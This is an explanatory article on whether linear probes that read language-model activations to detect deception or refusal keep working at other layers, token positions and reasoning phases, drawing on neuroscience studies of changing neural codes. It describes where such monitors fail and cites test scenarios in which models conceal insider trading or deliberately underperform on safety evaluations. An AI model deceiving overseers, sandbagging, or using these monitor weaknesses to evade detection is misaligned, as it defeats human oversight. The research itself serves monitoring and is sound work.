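# Do Linear Safety Probes Still Work at Other Layers, Token Positions and Phases of Reasoning?

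## What a linear safety probe reads, and where

A linear safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, and turns them into a score for a property such as deception, harmful intent or refusal. Developers want such scores because a model's text can look harmless when its internal computation does not, and a monitor that reads only the text may miss this. Probes also use much less compute than having a second language model check the transcript, because scoring one activation takes a single weighted sum rather than a full run of that model.

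Researchers train a probe on activations from one place in the model, usually a single layer and a particular set of tokens. In use, the probe often scores activations from elsewhere, such as the end of a long conversation or the middle of the model's reasoning. Whether those scores mean the same thing as in training depends on what the model computes at each place.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

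A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noted in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32, and each of its vectors has 4,096 numbers, according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. A probe's read-out point is the layer and token position from which it takes its activation.

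Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens into the current one. The other part, a small network called an MLP, works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so every token carries a running sum of everything the layers have written so far. This sum is the residual stream, and most probes read from it. If r(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, the update, which *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives in equivalent notation, is:

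r(ℓ+1, t) = r(ℓ, t) + Attn(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t)

The additive formula leaves out some details of real layers. One that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before the layer uses it.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information tends to persist. Elhage and colleagues describe it as remaining until a later layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do this by reading what an earlier layer wrote and writing its negative. A direction that carries information about deception at layer 20 may therefore also carry it at layer 25, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

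In a standard language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its activation depends only on those tokens. A probe on the last token of a question can therefore pick up what the model has computed about the question, but it can detect a lie in the coming answer only to the extent that the model has already begun to prepare it.

### The phases of a reasoning model's output

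A chat model receives a conversation as one string of tokens, in which fixed template tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. A reasoning model also writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before its answer, and more template tokens separate the trace from the answer. The table below annotates a short example from *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), which uses the format of Alibaba's Qwen models.

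| Phase | What stands there | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A system instruction, then "Can you teach me how to play soccer?" | Developer and user |
| Template tokens | A marker that closes the user's turn, one that opens the assistant's turn, one that opens the reasoning | Chat software |
| Reasoning trace | "Okay, the user is asking..." | Model |
| Closing tokens | A line break, a marker that ends the reasoning, two more line breaks | Model, in a fixed form |
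| Answer | "In order to play soccer..." | Model |

An agent (a model that acts through software tools) has a further phase, the tool call. Models format these phases differently, so an instruction such as "read the last token before the answer" picks out a different token in each model family. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a format, shared with Google's Gemma 4 models, that puts the reasoning in a named "thought" channel and wraps tool calls in their own pair of markers. DiffusionGemma still emits an empty thought channel when reasoning is switched off. Its developers also tell users to drop old reasoning from the conversation history, so a probe run over the tenth turn would read the earlier answers but not the reasoning that led to them.

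A template token is the same in every conversation, so a probe there can distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones only by using information that attention has carried to that position, and some of it may not arrive. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports better results from moving a probe off a template token. The probe distinguished short-term from long-term choices in a Qwen3 model. It first read the line break after the assistant marker and reached about 93% accuracy at its best layer. Moving it back a few tokens, to the last word of the choice, raised accuracy to 99.2% and increased the distance between the two classes' average activations from 2.62 to 30.30.

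Activations over a content word can reflect the word itself rather than whether the statement is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent true and false statements, and read the activation over the full stop. When they read the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, so all the statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether true or not.

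### From an activation to a score

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot in w·h means: multiply each coordinate of h by the matching weight and add up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it.

The method comes from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a trained network. They compared these probes to thermometers, which measure something without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Later layers cannot add information about the image, but they rearrange what they receive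 so that a flat boundary can better separate the classes. A linear probe can therefore fail at a layer even when the information is present there.

Researchers usually find w in one of two ways. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability,

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and adjusts w and b until the labelled training examples become as probable as possible. Most users add a penalty, with a strength written λ, that keeps the weights small and so discourages the probe from fitting accidents of a small dataset.

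The alternative needs no optimisation. Take the average activation of the positive examples, μ⁺, and of the negative examples, μ⁻, and subtract:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The constant b then only decides where zero falls, and b = −w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2 puts it halfway between the averages.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the truth direction is not perpendicular to the direction of an unrelated feature. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the feature's interference. The difference of means still points along the truth direction, provided the unrelated feature is equally common in both classes. The tilt helps on new data of the same kind, and Marks and Tegmark give a corrected version of their difference-of-means probe that tilts similarly. But the right amount of tilt depends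 on how the unrelated feature varies in the training data, and there is no reason to expect this variation to be the same at another token or layer.

Neither logistic regression nor the difference of means is best for every task. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better for steering (adding the direction to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour). The pattern reversed for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

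### Thresholds and AUROC

A probe needs a threshold to raise an alarm, and any case that scores above it counts as positive. A monitor is a probe with a threshold that runs while the model is in use. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and its recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. If three deceptive replies score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three honest ones score 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0, the deceptive reply scores higher in eight of the nine possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 1.0, the probe would flag two of the three deceptive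 replies and none of the honest ones.

Adding 5 to all six scores keeps their order, so the AUROC is still 0.89, but the threshold of 1.0 now flags every honest reply. This matters when someone moves a probe to a new layer or token, because the activations there can shift all the scores together. Reporting only AUROC would hide these false positives, while reporting only accuracy at the old threshold could make a good direction look useless.

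### A probe for strategic deception

The best-known deception probe comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built it for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta. They tried two training sets, one of simple role-play scenarios and one of contrasting instructions. Later work has mostly copied the second.

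That set consists of pairs of examples with the same true statement as the model's reply, one following an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to be deceptive. In the version that Bajwa and Poesio print, the reply stops at "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the recipe leaves out the last five tokens of the reply so that the statement has not yet turned out true or false, and the probe has to rely on the instruction's effect on the model's state. The instruction is also excluded, since it contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", which would reveal the label. In Bajwa and Poesio's example, 7 of the 56 tokens remain for training.

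Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They trained it with logistic regression (λ = 10) on 306 pairs, using the residual stream after layer 22. At test time the probe scores every token of the reply, and the reply's score is the average. Combining token scores into one is called pooling, and averaging is one way to do it. They set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of replies in ordinary chat data unrelated to deception.

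Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on situations much richer than the training pairs, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. The rebuilt probe reached an AUROC of 0.963 on a role-play test set from the same work, but caught only 86.7% of deceptive replies at that false-positive rate. Casademunt and colleagues say this matches the original result, so the 95–99% catch rate does not hold for every test set.

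These are good numbers for a probe trained on half-finished trivia, but they have clear limits. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a short summary of the work, notes that the probe scores much lower on ordinary chat than on the test scenarios, and may partly detect text about deception, whether or not anyone is deceiving. It gives high scores to some honest confessions of earlier lies. Sometimes the token scores look sensible but their average is wrong. GPT-4o, given only the transcript, did about as well as the best probes.

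The recipe also does worse on other models. Casademunt and colleagues searched all the layers of Qwen3-32B and ten wordings of the instructions, and the best combination reached only 0.791 on the role-play set. Natarajan and colleagues applied the default recipe to Google's Gemma 2 9B and found an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. On the dataset of lies told under pressure about facts the model knows, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe gave honest replies higher deception scores than deceptive ones more often than not. Yet probes trained on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained information that the standard probe missed.

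### Decodability and transfer

A probe can also work less well when it is moved to a different read-out point. Decodability is how well a probe works at the point where it was trained, and transfer is how well it works, unchanged, at another point. Alain and Bengio fitted a new probe at every layer, so their falling error curve shows decodability but doesn't test transfer. Many later layer-by-layer plots also show only decodability.

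Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes with different settings and measured how much each setting affected performance. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the choice among three layers for 2.7%, and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. Each probe was used at the layer it was trained on, so the small layer effect suggests that any of the three layers would have been a reasonable place to train. The comparison didn't test whether a probe trained at layer 20 would still work at layer 31.

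The update formula gives a first idea of what would happen. Apply a probe from layer ℓ to the next layer, and its score becomes

w·r(ℓ+1, t) + b = [w·r(ℓ, t) + b] + w·[Attn(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t)]

which is the old score plus whatever the new layer wrote along w. If the layer writes little in that direction, the probe carries over. If it writes about the same amount for every example, the ranking survives and only the threshold needs to move. If it writes different amounts for different examples, the ranking itself can break. Moving to another token is less orderly, because the vector there is a separate running sum that started from a different word.

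A transfer matrix sets out both quantities for several read-out points at once. Each row is a place of training, each column a place of testing, and each cell an accuracy. The numbers here are invented, for one layer and equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases:

| Trained at | Tested at end of prompt | Tested in reasoning | Tested in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
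| Reasoning | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Answer | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The diagonal cells, from top left to bottom right, measure decodability, and all are high. The other cells measure transfer. A probe trained at the end of the prompt does nearly as well on the reasoning as one trained there, but it is close to guessing on the answer. A probe trained on the answer scores 0.96 in that same column, so the property is still readable there, but either its direction or its typical score has changed. If that probe had also scored 0.55, the more likely explanation would be that the property is no longer linearly readable. If every cell were high, one fixed probe could read the property at all three points, which is called a stable code. A high diagonal with low cells around it can indicate a dynamic code, a neuroscience term for a representation that stays decodable while its direction changes.

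Real transfer matrices need a baseline too. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) includes a seven-by-seven table for Google's Gemma-3-27B, with personas in place of read-out points and correlations in place of accuracies. Each cell shows how well a probe for one persona's task preferences predicts another's, alongside a baseline that measures how similar the two personas' preferences already were. Without the baseline, a probe could seem to transfer merely because the two personas had similar preferences. Every probe beat the baseline.

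The gap between decodability and transfer can be large. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained and tested on replies in which a model lied under instruction scored 1.000 at all five layers examined. Probes trained on the prompts of instructed lies and tested on the replies of spontaneous ones scored 0.500 at two layers, 0.638 at a third, and 0.873 and 0.851 at the other two. Both the kind of lie and the tokens changed between training and testing, so the lower scores cannot be attributed to the tokens alone. These figures also come from a single random seed.

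The contrast is even starker when a probe is moved between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 have the same number of layers and the same vector length, so a probe from one can be applied to the other without adjustment. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports an average AUROC of 0.966 for probes tested on their own model and 0.480 for probes transferred to the other, both on trivia tasks, with the transferred probes read at layer 25. Coordinates can have different meanings in different models even when the vectors are the same length. Two layers of a single model have more in common because they share a residual stream, but how much more has to be measured.

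Developers cannot avoid these moves, because they cannot train a probe at every point where they might need one. A 500-token reply from a 32-layer model contains 16,000 read-out points, and a long agent session contains millions. The deception probe was trained on a few tokens per example at one layer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a refusal probe on even less, using only the final token of each of 256 examples, read at the last layer. They then ran it with the same w and b on every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

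## Codes that change over time in the brain

Anyone who runs one fixed probe over every token of a conversation assumes that the property keeps the same direction throughout. Neuroscientists have tested the equivalent assumption about brains for more than a decade. Their decoders are usually linear classifiers, like probes, and many use the firing rates of recorded neurons as input, so 200 neurons give a vector of 200 numbers at each moment. In many experiments, a decoder trained at one moment works well at that moment but fails half a second later, although a new decoder trained at the later moment works.

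### Training at one moment and testing at the others

King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, presented a general method for finding this out, which they called temporal generalisation. Others call it cross-temporal decoding. They proposed it for electrodes inside the brain and also for EEG and MEG, which pick up the brain's electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head. The steps are:

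1. Record many repetitions of a task and line them up on a shared event, such as the appearance of a cue.
2. Set some of the repetitions aside for testing.
3. Cut the recordings into short time windows and train a separate decoder on each window, for example to distinguish a cue on the left from one on the right.
4. Test every decoder, unchanged, on every window of the repetitions set aside.
5. Enter the accuracies in a table, with training times as rows and test times as columns.

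This is a transfer matrix indexed by moments in time instead of read-out points. The high values fill a square if the code is stable and lie in a narrow band along the diagonal if it is dynamic.

An invented example with two neurons shows how a diagonal can arise. Early on, the left cue produces firing rates of (3, 1) and the right cue (1, 1). The difference-of-means decoder, w = (2, 0) with b = −4, scores the left cue +2 and the right cue −2. Half a second later, the left cue produces (1, 3) and the right cue still produces (1, 1). The old decoder now scores both −2, so it cannot distinguish them. A new decoder, w = (0, 2) with b = −4, scores them +2 and −2 again. Anyone who plotted only the diagonal would see perfect accuracy throughout and miss the change.

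*Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, a study of how listeners process speech, summarizes the matrix by how long an item can be decoded at all (measured along the diagonal) and how long a single decoder keeps working (measured along the rows). If the first duration is much longer than the second, the code is dynamic.

### From persistent activity to dynamic coding

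Much of this research concerns working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while an animal or person uses it. Curtis and Sprague (2021), in *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back*, trace the standard account to two laboratories, one American and one Japanese, that by 1971 had begun recording from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in macaque monkeys. Some neurons there kept firing above their usual rate for as long as the monkey had to remember something. Later experiments found that this firing depended on the location the monkey was remembering, lasted through delays of three or six seconds, and was weaker before the monkey made a mistake. If the same neurons hold a memory throughout the delay, a single decoder should be able to read it at any point.

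Stokes (2015), in *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex*, collected evidence against this account. In one task, monkeys saw an item and later had to recognise its learned partner. The first item set off rapidly changing activity, and a decoder trained at one moment did not work at another. The activity then settled into a quieter, stable state, where the item could still be decoded, but from a different pattern. In another experiment, monkeys had to remember a location while doing an attention task. Activity specific to the remembered location disappeared during the attention task, even on trials where the monkey later answered correctly, and returned afterwards.

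Stokes's explanation is that a memory can be held in temporary changes to the connections between neurons, without continuous firing. Activity alters the connections, which changes how the network responds to its next input. That response alters the connections again, so the pattern of firing keeps changing. The evidence is mostly indirect. For example, when a monkey was shown an irrelevant picture during the delay, its prefrontal cortex responded differently depending on what it was remembering. A direct test would require measuring connections between pairs of neurons, but only about 1–2% of recorded pairs have a direct connection that can be measured.

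A transformer has a loose counterpart to a silent memory. Information can be present in the activations of earlier tokens but absent from those of the current token until attention copies it there. A probe on the current token would not detect it before then.

### Activity that changes while the geometry stays the same

Recognising a learned partner requires the monkey to turn one memory into another, so the changing activity might reflect that conversion rather than memory itself. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, therefore used one of the simplest memory tasks, in which the monkey briefly sees a dot, waits, and then looks at where the dot was. They analysed recordings from four macaques in three versions of the task. The first had four locations and a fixed three-second delay (698 neurons). The second had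 eight locations and an unpredictable delay (139 neurons), and the third added a competing attention task (101 neurons).

Their measure is close to a comparison of probe directions. For each pair of locations they subtracted one average firing pattern from the other, which gives a difference-of-means direction. They did this separately in two random halves of the trials, A and B, and correlated the results across neurons:

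r(t₁, t₂) = corr[Δ_A(t₁), Δ_B(t₂)]

where Δ is the difference between the two locations' averages. The subtraction removes any change that affects both locations equally, so a mere shift of all the scores cannot lower the correlation. A weaker signal at t₂ still could. To exclude that, Spaak and colleagues called the code dynamic only when r(t₁, t₂) was significantly lower than both r(t₁, t₁) and r(t₂, t₂). Probe studies need the same double comparison.

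The code kept changing while the dot was visible and shortly afterwards. About one second after the dot appeared (0.8 seconds in the eight-location version), the code became stable for the rest of the delay. In the fixed-delay version, it changed again when the monkey moved its eyes. The matrix therefore had a narrow diagonal at the start, followed by a square.

A failure to transfer can mean that different neurons are active at the two times, which is how *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* interprets it in EEG data. Spaak and colleagues found that this was only part of the explanation. Neurons did become active in a consistent order, but 83 of the 324 location-selective neurons in the first version also changed the location to which they responded most. These changes happened mainly between phases of the task, such as from cue to delay or from delay to eye movement. Within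 the delay, only about 5% of neurons changed, the rate expected by chance. When the researchers simulated neurons with fixed preferences, the code became less dynamic but was still far from stable.

The geometry of the activity patterns, meanwhile, hardly changed. Spaak and colleagues measured the distance between the patterns for every pair of the eight locations, once early in the cue period and once in the delay. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.91, so locations with similar patterns early in the cue period tended to have similar patterns in the delay, even though the patterns had changed.

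A rotation has this effect. Suppose that the activity h becomes h′ = Rh + c, where R is a rotation and c a constant shift. All the distances stay the same, but the old probe w will generally fail. The rotated probe Rw works exactly as well as before, apart from its threshold:

(Rw)·h′ = w·h + (Rw)·c

Real neural activity need not change by a pure rotation, and a correlation of 0.91 leaves room for other changes. For a monitor, preserved geometry would mean that a newly trained probe should do about as well as the old one did. It doesn't help the old probe, because correcting that probe would require knowing R.

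### Code-morphing and the stable subspace

A distractor can change how the brain encodes a memory, even after the code has settled. In *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing*, Parthasarathy, Tang and colleagues (2019) recorded 256 prefrontal neurons in two macaques. A red square marked a location to remember. One second after it disappeared, a green square appeared somewhere else as a distractor, and after another one-second delay the monkey had to look at the red square's location. Decoders trained on one delay worked within that delay but did significantly worse on the other. Parthasarathy and colleagues call this change code-morphing.

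The monkeys still remembered the location, so the researchers asked whether some part of the activity had stayed constant. They first compressed the recordings to 58 dimensions. Then they searched for a projection U, from 58 dimensions down to eight, that minimised

‖U(D₁ − D₂)‖ − (β/2)(‖U D₁ᵃᵛ‖ + ‖U D₂ᵃᵛ‖)

D₁ and D₂ contain the activity in the two delays, and the versions marked "av" are the same activity with its mean subtracted. The first term favors a U that makes the activity in the two delays similar. The other terms favor a U that keeps information about the location, because otherwise a projection that mapped everything to zero would be optimal. The researchers set β, the weight on keeping information, to 0.1.

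The search found a stable subspace, a set of directions in which a decoder trained in either delay worked in the other without significant loss of accuracy. Using only this subspace reduced accuracy within each delay very little. Decoders trained and tested in the first delay were right 69.8% of the time using all 58 dimensions and 68.3% using the subspace. In the second delay, the figures were 71.0% and 70.4%. Guessing among the seven possible locations would be right 14% of the time.

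A search this flexible might have found a stable subspace in almost any data, so the researchers tested it by shuffling the locations in the second delay relative to the first. The search then failed. A subspace fitted on four of the locations also worked for the other three. The subspace worked during the distractor period and the start of the second delay, neither of which the search had used. It did not work when the red square appeared or in the first half-second afterward, so it was stable for only part of the task.

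A stable subspace may have existed because the activity for different locations moved from the first delay to the second along more nearly parallel paths in the real data than in the shuffled data. If every location's activity had shifted by the same vector, a probe trained on the first delay would have needed at most a new threshold to work on the second. The actual shifts were less uniform, because many neurons also changed which location they responded to.

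It is unknown whether any part of the brain reads this subspace. When the monkeys made mistakes, there was less information about the location both inside and outside the subspace, and the two losses did not differ significantly. Parthasarathy and colleagues note that a direct test would involve changing the activity inside or outside the subspace and observing the effect on downstream regions, which was not possible with the stimulation technology of the time.

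The experiment suggests that even if a probe trained on the prompt fails on the answer, another direction may work on both. Finding that direction requires labelled examples from both phases. The result also depends on the search method. When the researchers used a published method that finds the directions along which time-averaged activity varies most, the resulting subspace was stable before the distractor but changed after it.

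### Regions and conditions with more stable codes

Whether a code changes over time depends partly on the brain area. *Beyond the brain-computer interface* (Loriette, Amengual and Ben Hamed, 2022) reviews an experiment in which macaques directed their attention to a location without moving their eyes. In the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area, a decoder trained at one time worked at all times after the cue. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), further back in the brain, decoders did not transfer from one time to another within the same trial. Both areas carried the same information during the same task, yet how well decoders transferred across time in one area would have been a poor guide to how well they transferred in the other. Similarly, how well a probe transfers across token positions at one layer of a language model may be a poor guide to how well probes transfer at another layer.

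The stability of a code also depends on whether the information is still in view. Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo (2017), in *Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features*, recorded 272 prefrontal neurons while two macaques kept track of the direction of a field of moving dots. The dots stayed on the screen in half of the conditions and disappeared in the other half, so the monkey had to remember the direction. For each time at which they trained a decoder, the researchers calculated the share of test times at which its accuracy did not differ significantly from its accuracy at the training time. The share was 70% when the dots stayed visible and 33% when they had disappeared.

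Yet in both conditions, decoders performed above chance at almost every combination of training and test times, starting about a quarter of a second after the dots appeared. Judged only by whether transfer beat chance, both codes would have seemed stable. A monitor that must catch most harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate needs much more than above-chance transfer.

### Why a memory might start in a different direction

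Dynamic coding may be less wasteful than it looks. Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, argue that it is often inefficient to put a memory straight into the pattern of activity where it will end up.

The researchers used recurrent neural networks, in which each unit's activity at one step depends on the activity of all the units at the step before. The networks had to remember one of six cues through a delay, and the researchers optimised both the connections and the starting activity. In some networks, every connection had to be equally strong in both directions. The best starting activity for these networks was a noisy version of the final pattern, and one decoder worked throughout the delay. Real brains are unlikely to meet this symmetry requirement. In networks without it, the best starting activity was nearly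 perpendicular to the final pattern. Decoders trained late in the delay then did poorly at the beginning, and forcing the memory to start in its final directions made it harder to decode at the end.

A small invented network shows why. Unit 1 keeps its activity and receives input from unit 2, while unit 2 loses half its activity at every step:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5·x₂(t)

If an input of size 1 goes directly into unit 1, that unit's activity stays at 1 indefinitely. If the same input goes into unit 2 instead, unit 1's activity starts at 0, then rises to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 as it approaches 2. The indirect route produces a memory twice as strong from the same input, so noise is less likely to obscure it. But a decoder trained on late activity, which would read unit 1, would fail at the first step because all of the information is still in unit 2.

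The indirect route takes time, so it helps only if there is a delay. Stroud and colleagues point out that the direct route is better when the information is needed immediately.

They then looked for signs of this in recordings from two monkeys, with 438 and 625 prefrontal neurons. Decoders trained late in the delay performed near chance when tested while the cue was visible, and improved over the first second after it. Decoders tested at their own training time were close to perfect throughout the cue and delay, so a silent memory can't explain the poor transfer in this task. Random starting directions would produce a similar pattern of decoding accuracy, so the researchers also fitted a model of the network's dynamics to the recordings. As the theory predicts, early activity lay mostly along the directions that the fitted network would amplify most, and later moved away from them. The evidence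 is good for this kind of task, but the crucial model-fitting step depends on a linear approximation to the brain's dynamics.

### Keeping successive items apart

*From Thought to Action* (Zhang, Lévy and colleagues, 2025) used EEG and MEG to record brain activity in 35 skilled typists, who memorised short sentences and typed them without seeing the letters on a screen. A key press lasted about a tenth of a second, but the letter was decodable for about 1.1 seconds, so the signals for neighbouring letters overlapped. Up to five successive letters were decodable from the MEG signal at a single moment.

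Each letter's direction kept changing. A decoder trained at the moment of the key press worked for only 280 milliseconds. At any moment, then, the letter being typed and the one about to follow were at different stages of the same path, and different decoders picked them out. Larger units moved more slowly:

| Unit | How long it was decodable | How long one decoder worked |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1.1 s | 0.28 s |
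| Syllable | 1.4 s | 0.32 s |
| Word | 2.8 s | 0.36 s |
| Context (the sentence so far) | 3.0 s | 0.78 s |

These signals are faint. For the first letter of a word, accuracy peaked 8.1 percentage points above the baseline, so "decodable" here means statistically reliable but far from accurate enough for an alarm. MEG also combines signals from large areas of the brain, so a diagonal matrix could arise if each region had a stable code and passed the letter on to the next region.

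Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, largely answer that objection. They analysed recordings from two patients who could no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS, made as the patients tried to say about 20,000 sentences. Each patient had four implants, each 3.2 millimetres wide with 64 electrodes. All eight implants gave a diagonal matrix, so the code changed within a single small patch of cortex. A decoder trained on brain activity from one second before a speech sound began failed one second after it began, although the sound could still be decoded then. On average, a decoder worked for 1.0 second for speech sounds, 1.6 seconds for syllables and 2.5 seconds for words.

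Artificial networks can learn a similar arrangement. In *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) trained recurrent networks on nine versions of the N-back task, in which the network sees a series of objects and must judge whether the current one matches the one shown N steps earlier. The networks stored objects by age rather than in fixed slots. An object seen one step ago occupied one set of directions, then moved to another set when the next object arrived. A decoder for the object from one step ago would therefore read a different object at each step.

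Whether a decoder transferred between tasks depended on the type of network. In the simplest recurrent networks, a decoder trained during one task also worked during others. In GRUs and LSTMs, which have gates that control what they keep and discard, the decoding directions were specific to the task. Both types had learned the tasks well, so we can't tell from good performance alone whether a decoder will transfer.

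### From brains to language models

Gadonneix and colleagues compare their result to the way transformers encode the position of each token. It is tempting to go further and expect probes on language models to fail as decoders do on brains. Written out, the argument is:

1. In brains, information can stay decodable while its direction changes.
2. The change is useful, because it keeps successive items apart or loads a memory more efficiently.
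3. A language model working through a long text has the same needs.
4. Training therefore leads it to a similar solution, and a probe trained at one token will fail at others.

There is good evidence that codes in the brain can change over time, but they don't always. They were mostly stable in three cases: late in a delay, in the frontal eye field, and while a stimulus was still visible.

The evidence that the change is useful is weaker. Stroud and colleagues derived a benefit mathematically and found the predicted pattern in two monkeys. The studies of typing and speech show that successive items occupy different directions, but not that people would type or speak worse if the items shared a direction.

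The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a language model has the same needs. In a small patch of cortex, each new item arrives in the same neurons as the last. A transformer gives every token its own vector at every layer and keeps the earlier ones available to attention, so a new token cannot overwrite an old one. Position encoding provides attention with the order of the tokens, which would stay separate without it. It also doesn't necessarily rotate the directions that a probe reads. Llama and Qwen models use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares but not the residual stream. The original transformer added a position vector p to each token's vector at the input. By itself, this changes the score of a probe with weights w by the same amount, w·p, for every text at a given position, which only moves the threshold.

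The vector at one token still has to hold the current word, information that attention has copied from earlier tokens, and information for predicting the next word. A template token at the end of a long prompt may gather information about several people or requests. If they all used the same direction, a later layer could not distinguish them, so there is some reason to expect separate directions there.

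Training may lead transformers to a similar solution even though they use the same weights at every position. Recurrent networks also reuse their weights at every step, and the ones that Stroud and colleagues and Lei and colleagues trained still developed changing codes. Weight reuse is a common objection because it favours a stable code, since a later layer that reads a property from one direction will read from that direction at every token.

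The stronger objection is that information takes a different route in a transformer than in a recurrent network. In a recurrent network, a memory from 100 steps ago has gone through the weights 100 times, and each pass can rotate its representation. In a transformer, attention can copy information from 100 tokens back in a single step. This access to earlier tokens is more like the situation of the monkeys that could still see the dots than that of the monkeys that had to remember them, and the code was more stable when the dots were visible.

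The residual stream is also a reason to expect stability across layers, but not across tokens, since it does not run from one token to the next. In some ways, depth in a transformer resembles time in the brain more closely than token position does, because information at a given token passes through one layer after another. However, each layer has different weights, while a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step.

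### What the analogy predicts for probes

The brain experiments suggest the hypothesis that probes fail to transfer mainly between phases, and less because of distance alone. In monkeys, neurons' selectivity changed between cue, delay and response, and a distractor changed a previously stable code. A transfer matrix for a reasoning model might therefore have high values within the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and low values between them.

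Decoders for lasting properties should transfer further than decoders for fleeting ones. In the typing study, a decoder for context worked almost three times as long as one for letters. By analogy, a probe for a user's harmful intent should transfer across token positions better than a probe for whether the current statement is false.

If a probe fails at a new layer, token position or phase of reasoning, it should be easy to retrain it there or to train one probe on examples from both the original setting and the new one. A combined probe needs the controls that Parthasarathy and colleagues used: a test on phases left out of training and a comparison with shuffled labels.

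These experiments cannot establish that a particular probe will fail on a particular model. The monkeys chose among four to eight locations or directions, and no experiment here involved anything like deception. A direction in a model's activations may also change its meaning during a long conversation for reasons that do not apply to a three-second delay.

Aligning the data is also harder in text. Cross-temporal decoding depends on lining up trials by a shared event, and Loriette and colleagues note that this is already difficult for attention, because nobody can observe when it shifts. In text, token 400 may be mid-reasoning in one conversation and in the answer in another, so averaging across conversations by token position would blur a sharp change into a gradual one. Counting tokens from an identifiable event, such as the marker that ends the reasoning, avoids some of this blurring.

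In other respects, language models are much easier to study than brains. A researcher can record every activation, repeat the same input exactly, and add or remove a direction to see whether the output changes. Parthasarathy and colleagues could not do this last experiment.

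## Five reasons a moved probe can fail

A probe that works at one read-out point can fail at another for five reasons. The direction may have rotated, or all the scores may have shifted so that the old threshold is wrong. The sign may have reversed. The information may be missing at the new point. Or the probe may have only ever detected something that accompanied the intended property in the training data. These causes can occur together and need different repairs, but a low score alone isn't enough to tell which are present.

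| Cause | What happens at the new point | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The property is readable, but along another direction | A probe retrained there works |
| Shifted scores | The ranking holds, but all the scores move up or down | The old probe works again with a new threshold |
| Reversed sign | Positive examples score below negative ones | AUROC is clearly below 0.5 |
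| Missing information | No linear probe can read the property | A probe retrained there fails too |
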